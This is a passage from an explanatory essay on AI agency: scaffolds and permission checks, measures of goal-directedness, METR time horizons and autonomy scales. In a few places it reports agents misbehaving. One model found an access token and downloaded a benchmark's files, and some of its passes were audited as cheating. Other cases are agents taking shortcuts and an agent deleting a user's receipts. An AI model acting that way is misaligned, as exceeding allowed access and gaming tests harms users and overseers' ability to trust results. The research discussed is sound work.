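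The approval set-up works only if the scaffold enforces it. If a developer instead gives the model full access and writes "ask before deleting" in its instructions, compliance depends on the model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that could cancel a flight the customer had already taken, because the rule against this appeared only in its instructions. In the paper's tests, agents given rules only as instructions broke software-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Adding checks to the scaffold eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

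### Is the agency in the weights or in the scaffold?

In the inbox example, agency seems to come from the scaffold. Boaz Barak's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) defends a related view, that most of an agent's intelligence comes from something that isn't an agent. Barak, a computer scientist, compares a pretrained model to a forklift, which lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter but leaves the driver to decide where the load goes. He suggests that if someone built a share-trading agent on GPT-4, pretraining would account for 99.9% of the computation, with only a thin layer of fine-tuning and prompts on top. His reason is that a model can train for trillions of steps on existing text, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward at each step. He accepts that people can build agents this way, and that a GPT model can imitate an agent if prompted to.

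Gwern, who argued on economic grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools, sees much more agency in the predictor itself. Nearly all of its training text came from people, who are agents, so learning to predict the text amounts to learning to imitate agents. Language models write plans even when nobody has asked for one, and they can give a robot useful directions without any training on robots. A common reply is that they show no drive to change the world, since they respond to a prompt and then produce nothing until the next one.

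Part of this dispute is about what counts as agency. Barak seems right that a base model has no lasting goal of its own, and Gwern seems right that it has learned much of the behaviour an agent needs. Qin and colleagues' results fit both views. Two of their strongest base models tested their own code in 77% and 86% of attempts, which is high for models not yet trained as assistants, but they needed another model to write the opening steps.

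Post-training made the models much more persistent. After a failed test, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B made another valid edit 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the post-trained version. For a second model, MiMo-V2.5, the figure rose from 28% to 57%. MiMo also explicitly submitted its work in 89% of attempts after post-training, up from 27%. The base and post-trained versions ran in different set-ups, so training may not explain the whole gap.

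*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives more detail by running one model in the same scaffold at several points in its training. The tasks required the model to use a live computer terminal, which sometimes stalled.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Released model, after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks passed** | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
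| **Attempts with a long run of interrupt or quit commands** | 12.9% | 11.6% | Below 1% |
| **Usual response when stuck** | Repeats the same commands | Varies the commands, sometimes waits | Waits |

Before reinforcement learning, the model persisted uselessly, in the worst case repeating the same block of reasoning 76 times in a row. Reinforcement learning stopped most of the exact repetition. The model learned to wait consistently only in the final round of fine-tuning, where the demonstrations showed waiting in 70% of the turns that followed unchanged output. The released model passed nearly twice as many tasks as the earliest version in little more than half as many turns, so the number of turns would be a bad measure of persistence.

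This comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because the final fine-tuning had used this scaffold and reinforcement learning had not. Some of the late improvement came just from learning the scaffold's required format.

The released model also took unwanted initiative. In one task it had to recover data from a damaged database, but opening the database deleted the log it needed. The model found an access token on the computer, located the benchmark's public files on GitHub and downloaded another copy of the log. An audit classed 24 of its 500 passes as some form of cheating. The developers audited only the released version, so we can't tell at which stage this behaviour appeared.

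Imitation doesn't always change a model this much. *AgentHabit* (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model on the trajectories of a Claude Opus model and compared the two models' habits on everyday tasks. Gemma's similarity score with Opus barely changed, going from 0.604 to 0.601 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.607 with preference tuning. The result in *K2-Horizon* may differ because its final fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and included demonstrations from the same scaffold used in the test.

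Barak's 99.9% figure also looks out of date. The data *K2-Horizon* describes for its later training stages totals 1.17 trillion tokens, about 6% of the 20 trillion the developers planned for pretraining. That is still a small share, but too large to call a thin layer. The share may keep growing, and *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open whether more reinforcement learning could produce agency that doesn't belong to the Assistant character. If it did, the Assistant's behavior in conversation would be a poor guide to what the model does as an agent.

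The scaffold also strongly affects what an agent can do. Qin and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen3.5-35B on a sample of 100 bugs, changing only the format in which it had to write its thoughts and commands. The model fixed 4% of the bugs when it used JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it used a looser one. Swapping one base model for another while keeping the scaffold fixed made a similar difference. These figures measure success rather than agency, but they make it hard to attribute an agent's abilities to the model or the scaffold alone.

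Agency seems to belong to the combined system of weights and scaffold. The weights guide what the agent tries next and when it gives up, while the scaffold provides the actions available to it and limits their use. This division can change. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how post-training transfers successful strategies for using software from external instructions into the weights.

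This affects safety because developers can read and edit a permission check far more easily than they can find and change a learned behavior in the weights. But scaffolds are also easy to add. Bolin notes that Codex can connect to any model with a compatible interface, so a developer who releases a text-only model can't count on it staying text-only if others can run it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds that a poor scaffold can hide a model's capabilities, and that a small fix to the scaffold may then improve its performance by a large and unexpected amount. The change of format in Qin and colleagues' experiment is an example.

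### Why a narrow tool rarely becomes an agent this way

The bird classifier couldn't tidy an inbox if it were put in the same loop. It accepts only photographs, so it couldn't process the request or any error message the scaffold returned. Its output would always be the name of a bird, which the scaffold couldn't interpret as a tool call.

Further training wouldn't do much to turn the classifier into an agent. It learned from labelled photographs, which contain no record of anyone carrying out a plan, so it has no purposeful behaviour for fine-tuning to draw out. Reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward, because the classifier would never succeed at a task, however many attempts it made. A developer could replace its inputs and outputs and train it on text, but that would amount to building a different model.

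A programmer can still make the classifier part of a system that acts. For example, a program could sound an alarm at a fish farm whenever the classifier detects a heron. But the programmer chooses the goal and the response in advance, so the system couldn't try anything else if the herons got used to the noise.

Narrow systems can instead become highly capable agents through self-play, as AlphaZero did. This works well for chess, but few everyday jobs come with complete rules and an easy way to practice them millions of times.

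Developers now build most narrow agents for office work by giving a general language model only the functions that the job requires. The airline agent that Hong and colleagues describe, for example, can look up bookings and issue refunds, but it can't browse the internet or run its own code. The model's other abilities remain in its weights, so the agent stays narrow only as long as the scaffold keeps those limits in place.

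## Can a system's pursuit of goals be measured?

Goal-directedness is one component of agency, and people usually judge it informally. That works for a coding agent that keeps editing until the tests pass, but gives no clear answer for a thermostat. Several researchers have therefore tried to calculate how goal-directed a system is. Most of their methods start from Daniel Dennett's view that a system has goals to the extent that treating it as having goals helps us predict its behavior.

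Dennett contrasts two ways of making predictions. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The physical stance suits a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground wouldn't. A Go program suits the intentional stance. Its parameters determine every move, but a decent player who assumed that the program wants to win would guess its next move better than someone who had read through all the parameters.

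Under Dennett's view, we only have to know which description of the program better predicts its behavior, not whether the program has anything like a human desire. Researchers can calculate how well each description predicts that behavior.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, while an "agent" description gives a goal that the system optimises. We can describe any system either way. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

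The calculation starts from even odds and then uses the system's behaviour:

```
P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)
```

Here A is the probability that the agent description gives to the actions the system took, and D is the probability that the device description gives them.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device description was a table giving the triangle's next move for each combination of its previous move and what was directly ahead. Since they didn't know which table was right, they averaged over all possible tables. Their agent description assumed that the triangle was taking the best route to one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

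| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted its path better than the assumption that it had the goal of avoiding walls.

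The result can depend heavily on what the agent description allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An agent description that allowed an occasional change of goal easily beat the device description, but one that required a single goal throughout lost to it.

These odds measure how confident we should be that the agent description is better, not how goal-directed the system is. If we watched the triangle for ten times as long, the odds would become far more extreme even if its behaviour stayed the same. The method also considers only the goals that the researchers list, which is easy to do with four balloons but much harder with a general-purpose assistant.

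### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that is a matter of degree. It is the amount by which a goal helps to predict a system's actions, compared with guessing at random. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

```
MEG_U(π) = max over m in M_U of  E_π [ Σ_D ( ln m(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]
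```

- π is the system's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation.
- U is the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome and represents the goal we are testing.
- D is a decision, and Σ_D adds up the terms for all the decisions in the task.
- Pa_D is what the system observes before making that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of actions it can choose from.
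- M_U is a set of imaginary policies. For every possible level of success at U, it contains the most random policy that reaches that level.
- m is one of these imaginary policies, and m(D | Pa_D) is the probability it gives to the action that the system takes.
- E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The imaginary policies have as much randomness, or entropy, as possible, so that they build in no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. They cover every level of success, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal.

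MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse. A piece of cheese is on the mouse's left or right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side it is on, and goes one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. Each imaginary policy goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability p, so its average log-probability for the mouse's actions is

```
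0.9 × ln p + 0.1 × ln(1 − p)
```

This is highest when p is 0.9, where it equals −0.325. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, and its average is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.37 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms.)

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
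| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In the bottom rows, a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the maximum score for the goal of obtaining it, which looks odd. MacDermott and colleagues point out that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They suggest giving such a mouse a negative score if we want to distinguish it from one that always gets the cheese.

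We can read the score as evidence. Watching the 90% mouse ten times would typically give us about 3.7 nats in favour of the cheese-seeking explanation, or odds of about 40 to 1 over random movement. Unlike the odds in *Agents and Devices*, MEG is an average over repeated runs, so watching more runs makes the estimate more accurate without pushing it up.

Several properties of MEG seem right. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. The score also falls when success becomes easier. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching a target on a small grid. As they made the target bigger, the policy's score fell, because more aimless policies would also have ended up there.

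If we don't know a system's goal, we can search through many possible utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a content recommender suspected of trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. They also prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. This could make long-term goals easier to detect, because an agent with a goal for next week should already look goal-directed about tomorrow.

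MEG is less helpful with the thermostat. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. MEG compares the goal only with random behaviour. Orseau and colleagues also compare it with a simple rule, so their method can put the thermostat on the borderline.

The score also doesn't separate how much a system wants something from how good it is at getting it. Suppose two mice want the cheese equally, but one picks the correct side 90% of the time and the other, which has a blocked nose, only 80%. The mouse with the blocked nose scores about half as much as the other.

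### Does the model use the abilities it has?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

```
goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)
```

"Actual" is the model's average performance on a task, "random" is the performance of a system that picks actions at random, and "full use" is how well the model would do if it used all its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, suppose random actions build a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model capable of building one 16.8 cm high builds one of 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model could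 build a lower tower and still score 1.

Estimating "full use" is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues gave models a set of three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and used four tasks:

- **Information gathering.** Build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of around 10%.
- **Cognitive effort.** Given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
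- **Plan and execute.** Do the same, but also build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears.
- **Combined.** Build two nearly equal towers without knowing the heights in advance.

They then tested each part of a task separately. To test information gathering, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation that applied errors of the same size to every block and picked the two that seemed tallest. The simulated tower was their estimate of what the model could do if it fully used its measuring ability.

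The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results were too uncertain to tell whether they fell short. The clearest failing was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then started building without taking any more.

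Long conversations can make a model perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues checked whether this explained the models' shortfall. They led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of fully using its abilities.

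The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But all four tasks involve stacking blocks, so we don't know whether the ranking would hold for fixing software or booking flights.

A low score also may not mean that a model lacks goals. The test measures only how far the model pursues the goal in its instructions, and the model could have a strong goal of some other kind. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops after one measurement could be putting brevity ahead of building the tower.

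### Evidence from newer models

All eight models are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that GPT-3.5, one of the eight, solved none of their planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 out of 360, and the best specialised planning program solved 234. We can't infer from this large gain in ability what a newer model would score for goal-directedness, because "full use" rises with ability. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the block tasks on current models.

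The closest recent test is probably *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026). Writing a reusable script uses some of an agent's budget now and helps only if the script is useful again later, so an agent with a limited budget should choose carefully which scripts to write. *AllocBench* presents this problem first as an abstract exercise and then as actual programming. All four frontier models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose almost optimally in the exercise but badly when they had to write the scripts. The models seem to have an ability that they didn't use when programming, although recognizing that the same reasoning applies to real scripts may be a separate ability that they lack.

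*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes agents that came across a solution researchers had planted for their task and didn't use it. A language model reviewed these cases and found none in which the agent had rejected the solution as suspicious. In more than 96% of cases on a set of software bugs, the agents' reasoning never mentioned the solution. A separate test confirmed that the models could use such information. Still, many developers would be pleased if an agent ignored a planted answer, since agents can make fuller use of their abilities in unwanted ways, as the *K2-Horizon* model did when it downloaded a benchmark's files.

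Users can now adjust a model's reasoning effort, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares agents at different settings on the same tasks, with the same prompts and scaffold. At higher settings, the agents checked their own work more but also took more shortcuts, such as looking up existing answers. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the average cost was as much as 42 times that of the cheapest setting. A score like Everitt and colleagues' would therefore describe a model at one setting and might be quite different at another.

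Another approach uses models' self-reports. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and their ratings correlated with the quality of their work at around 0.33 to 0.41. The correlation could arise because motivation improves the work or because models give high ratings to the kinds of task they are good at. Coding tasks, for example, got higher ratings than counting to a billion.

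Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and found that each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. They then set the models writing and translation tasks as competitions in which the best entry would bring about an outcome the model ranked high or low. If the rankings worked as goals, the models should have produced better work for the high-ranked outcomes. Judges who couldn't see the reward preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

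The models could do better work when told to. Judges preferred the work done after a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something generally harmful made the work worse, and judges preferred it to work done without the promise only 40.5% of the time. Some features of the situation clearly affect how hard a model tries, but on these tasks the model's own ranking of outcomes doesn't seem to. A model's stated preferences are therefore a poor substitute for a test of what it pursues.

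### Looking inside the model

A system can fail at a task because it has a false belief. If a mouse runs left because it believes the cheese is there, it is pursuing the cheese even if the cheese is on the right. A purely behavioural test may count this as a lack of goal-directedness. Good behaviour can also mislead, since a system with unwanted goals might behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals.

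*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal activity as well as its actions. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to find its way through grids to a target square. The model could see the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

The model mostly behaved as we would expect of a system trying to reach the target. It made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned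 from its training text that keys in games are worth having.

The researchers then trained probes, small programs used to extract information from the numbers inside a model as it runs. One probe, used to reconstruct the model's map of the grid, identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly from the model's activity just before the model began reasoning. The reconstructed map usually showed the target in about the right place but was less reliable for walls. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%, while a different probe became better at identifying the next move. The reasoning may replace a general picture of the grid with information about what to do next.

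Arghal and colleagues used the model's reconstructed map to check whether its wrong moves made sense on that map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes could be sensible moves based on a false picture of the grid.

That conclusion is plausible but far from secure. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed map, which is strange if the map guided them. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe, which had to assign the target to a single square even though its position was blurred. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps explained more of the model's moves than the real grid did,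 but extra candidates also make a match more likely.

A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. The researchers checked for this by altering the model's internal activity and seeing whether its moves changed. Altering a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain other positions. This leaves open whether the decoded map causes the model's behaviour.

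### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They support this with several awkward cases.

One case is a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for obtaining cheese, so a determined search looks the same as aimless wandering. MEG scores both as zero. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no answer, because random behaviour and full use of ability score equally, which makes the formula divide by zero. This doesn't seem very damaging, since an experiment without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse pursues it, and adding cheese fixes the problem.

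It is harder to decide how precisely to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or anything yellow. We can rule some of these out by swapping the cheese for yellow soap, but there are always finer distinctions that we haven't tested. Similarly, a coding agent trying to fix a bug would behave almost the same on most tasks as one trying to make the tests pass, so both goals would get similar scores. Their behaviour would differ only when the agent has a chance to pass the tests by cheating, and a researcher who never provides that chance could report a high score for the wrong goal.

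Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a known mathematical result. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone can't determine a system's goal. This is one reason they call for a further principle, such as a preference for simpler goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can watch each other. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell, and its best move depends on the answer. Calculating what a goal-directed mouse would do then involves one mouse's beliefs about the other's beliefs, and quickly becomes impractical. This is a serious limitation when measuring agents that negotiate or trade with people and with one another.

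Their objection to looking inside models is weaker. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from each network's parameters which task it had learned. They did no better than chance and concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. But they examined parameters, while Arghal and colleagues were able to decode a good deal from a model's activity during a task. However, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map and a plan, and had supplied the goal itself in the prompt.

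These points limit the measures but don't make them useless. Once two researchers agree on the goal, the available actions and the environment, they should calculate the same score for the same behaviour, and their predictions about what the system does next could turn out to be wrong. But they can't get a single number for how goal-directed a system is in general. Orseau and colleagues had already accepted this in 2018, when they called their probability subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say the measures aren't fundamentally misguided, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the methods only where they fit.

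The choice of assumptions could still mislead a regulator if a developer uses a score as reassurance. A developer who wants a low score can test for goals that the system doesn't pursue. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean that it is absent.

### Narrow tools and deployed foundation models

Narrow tools are relatively easy to score, but the scores are often of little use for judging safety. Suppose the bird classifier chooses among 500 species and is always right. Its MEG for the goal of giving correct labels is ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. That is nine times the MEG of a perfect mouse, mostly because the classifier has 500 options instead of two. The score confirms that the classifier is accurate, which its developers already knew. It doesn't mean the classifier is trying to bring about anything beyond the label.

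The measures can disagree about a narrow system that acts. A trading program that follows one short rule counts as a device under Orseau and colleagues' method, because the rule predicts every order exactly. In a market where the rule makes money, the same program could get a high MEG for profit, since it does much better than random trading. Testing it in a simulated market where the rule loses money would show that profit predicts its behaviour poorly, because the program would keep following the rule.

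A deployed foundation model is much harder to score. Its goal usually comes from the user's instructions, so the calculation has to cover how its behaviour changes with those instructions. Its actions include any text it could write and any tool call its scaffold allows, which makes MEG impractical to compute exactly. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring the text alone would be uninformative, because almost anything a model writes will fit some utility function over that text. The method also requires running different policies in the same environment, which researchers can do in a simulation but not in a customer's real inbox.

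Everitt and colleagues' method is easier to apply if the task breaks into parts that researchers can test separately. For an email agent, they could compare how carefully it checks a single message on its own with how carefully it checks each message when sorting thousands. If it checks much less carefully when sorting thousands, that would be useful to know before anyone lets it delete messages. The result would apply to that model with that scaffold, prompt and effort setting, and might not hold for unfamiliar tasks.

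Even an accurate score wouldn't show whether the goal was a good one, or whether the agent would pursue it by acceptable means. The agent that deleted the designer's tax receipts pursued its goal of a tidy inbox effectively, but by unacceptable means. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness, because the end doesn't justify every means. For a deployed agent, it is often more practical to measure how long a task it can complete and how much freedom it has while doing so.

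## How is the autonomy of AI systems judged in practice?

A system's autonomy can be judged in several ways, as the designer's email agent shows. The model may be able to sort 4,000 emails without help, but its scaffold may still require her approval before it deletes anything, and she may approve every request without reading it. Researchers therefore measure what an agent could do alone, what its software permits and what its user lets it do. A high result on one measure is only weak evidence of a high result on the others. Goal-directedness is a separate property, because an agent with complete freedom may still make little effort.

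### What an agent could do alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

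METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. It assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically.
2. It pays experts, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
3. It puts the model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
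4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model's chance of success is then 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

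The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long string of easy jobs doesn't count as a long task, so METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR then added much longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's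 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual values. Cotra's 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite then had few very long tasks and the human times for those were more often guesses. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons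 by a factor of 2.3.

Equal multiples of human time also represent unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A 50% success rate is far too low for many uses. The designer wouldn't want an agent that ruins half the inboxes it handles. But a 99% horizon is very hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates that it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks kept every model's score at or below 98%, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

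METR's original tasks are more self-contained than most work and have clearer criteria for success. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which tried six leading models on tasks from its own work and found that none met its standard for an employee. A week-long horizon is good evidence that a model can do a lot of checkable software work alone, but much weaker evidence that it can run an office.

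### What the software permits

A developer can limit an agent to far less than its model could do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) look for such limits by reading an agent's code without running it, which costs less and avoids the risk that the agent does damage during the test. They rated programs built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, on five attributes.

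| | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Conversation only | Functions chosen in advance | Can run any code |
| **Environment** | Limited internet access, memory and computing | A container that protects the host computer | The internet and the host computer |
| **Orchestration** | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
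| **Human involvement** | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| **Observability** | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some of these ratings depend on a single setting. For example, AutoGen's `human_input_mode` can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three levels of human involvement. Inspecting the designer's agent in the same way would quickly show whether it had to ask before deleting her receipts.

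Three researchers rated ten applications. Eight could run any code, and seven never consulted the user. GPT-Academic could run any code on the host computer but always consulted the user, so a single overall score would hide an important safeguard. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that whoever chooses a framework's defaults strongly influences the agents people build with it. Composio was an exception because it overrode the default and ran code outside the protective container.

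The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add custom functions that AutoGen's settings don't show. This is a serious weakness because the available actions largely determine how much harm an agent can do. The method also doesn't account for the model, so an agent would get the same rating whether it ran on GPT-3 or GPT-6 Astra.

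Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use a simpler scale with five levels, based on the user's role. Applied to the designer's inbox, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens in the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Operator | She decides what to archive and the agent archives it |
| **L2** | Collaborator | She and the agent plan and share the work |
| **L3** | Consultant | The agent leads but asks what she prefers |
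| **L4** | Approver | The agent works alone but asks before risky steps, such as deleting |
| **L5** | Observer | The agent does everything while she watches |

Staufer and colleagues applied this scale to the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, and agents that operate a web browser were at L4 to L5. Agents that companies build on business platforms often ran at L3 to L5 once deployed, and an event such as a new email could then trigger them with nobody present. One product can also cover several levels, as ChatGPT Agent did by ranging from L2 to L4, so its users may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions.

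These levels can make a user's control sound greater than it is. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was at L4 to L5, and its users couldn't easily intervene until it had finished. Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but four that ran autonomously documented none. Whether an approver reads the requests can't be determined from the code or the level.

### What users let agents do

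Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data to study how people supervise agents. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions but saw mostly software work. The other is Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The API covers thousands of customers in many fields, but the researchers could examine only single tool calls, which they couldn't link into sessions.

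Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This length didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to the increase, along with better models. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

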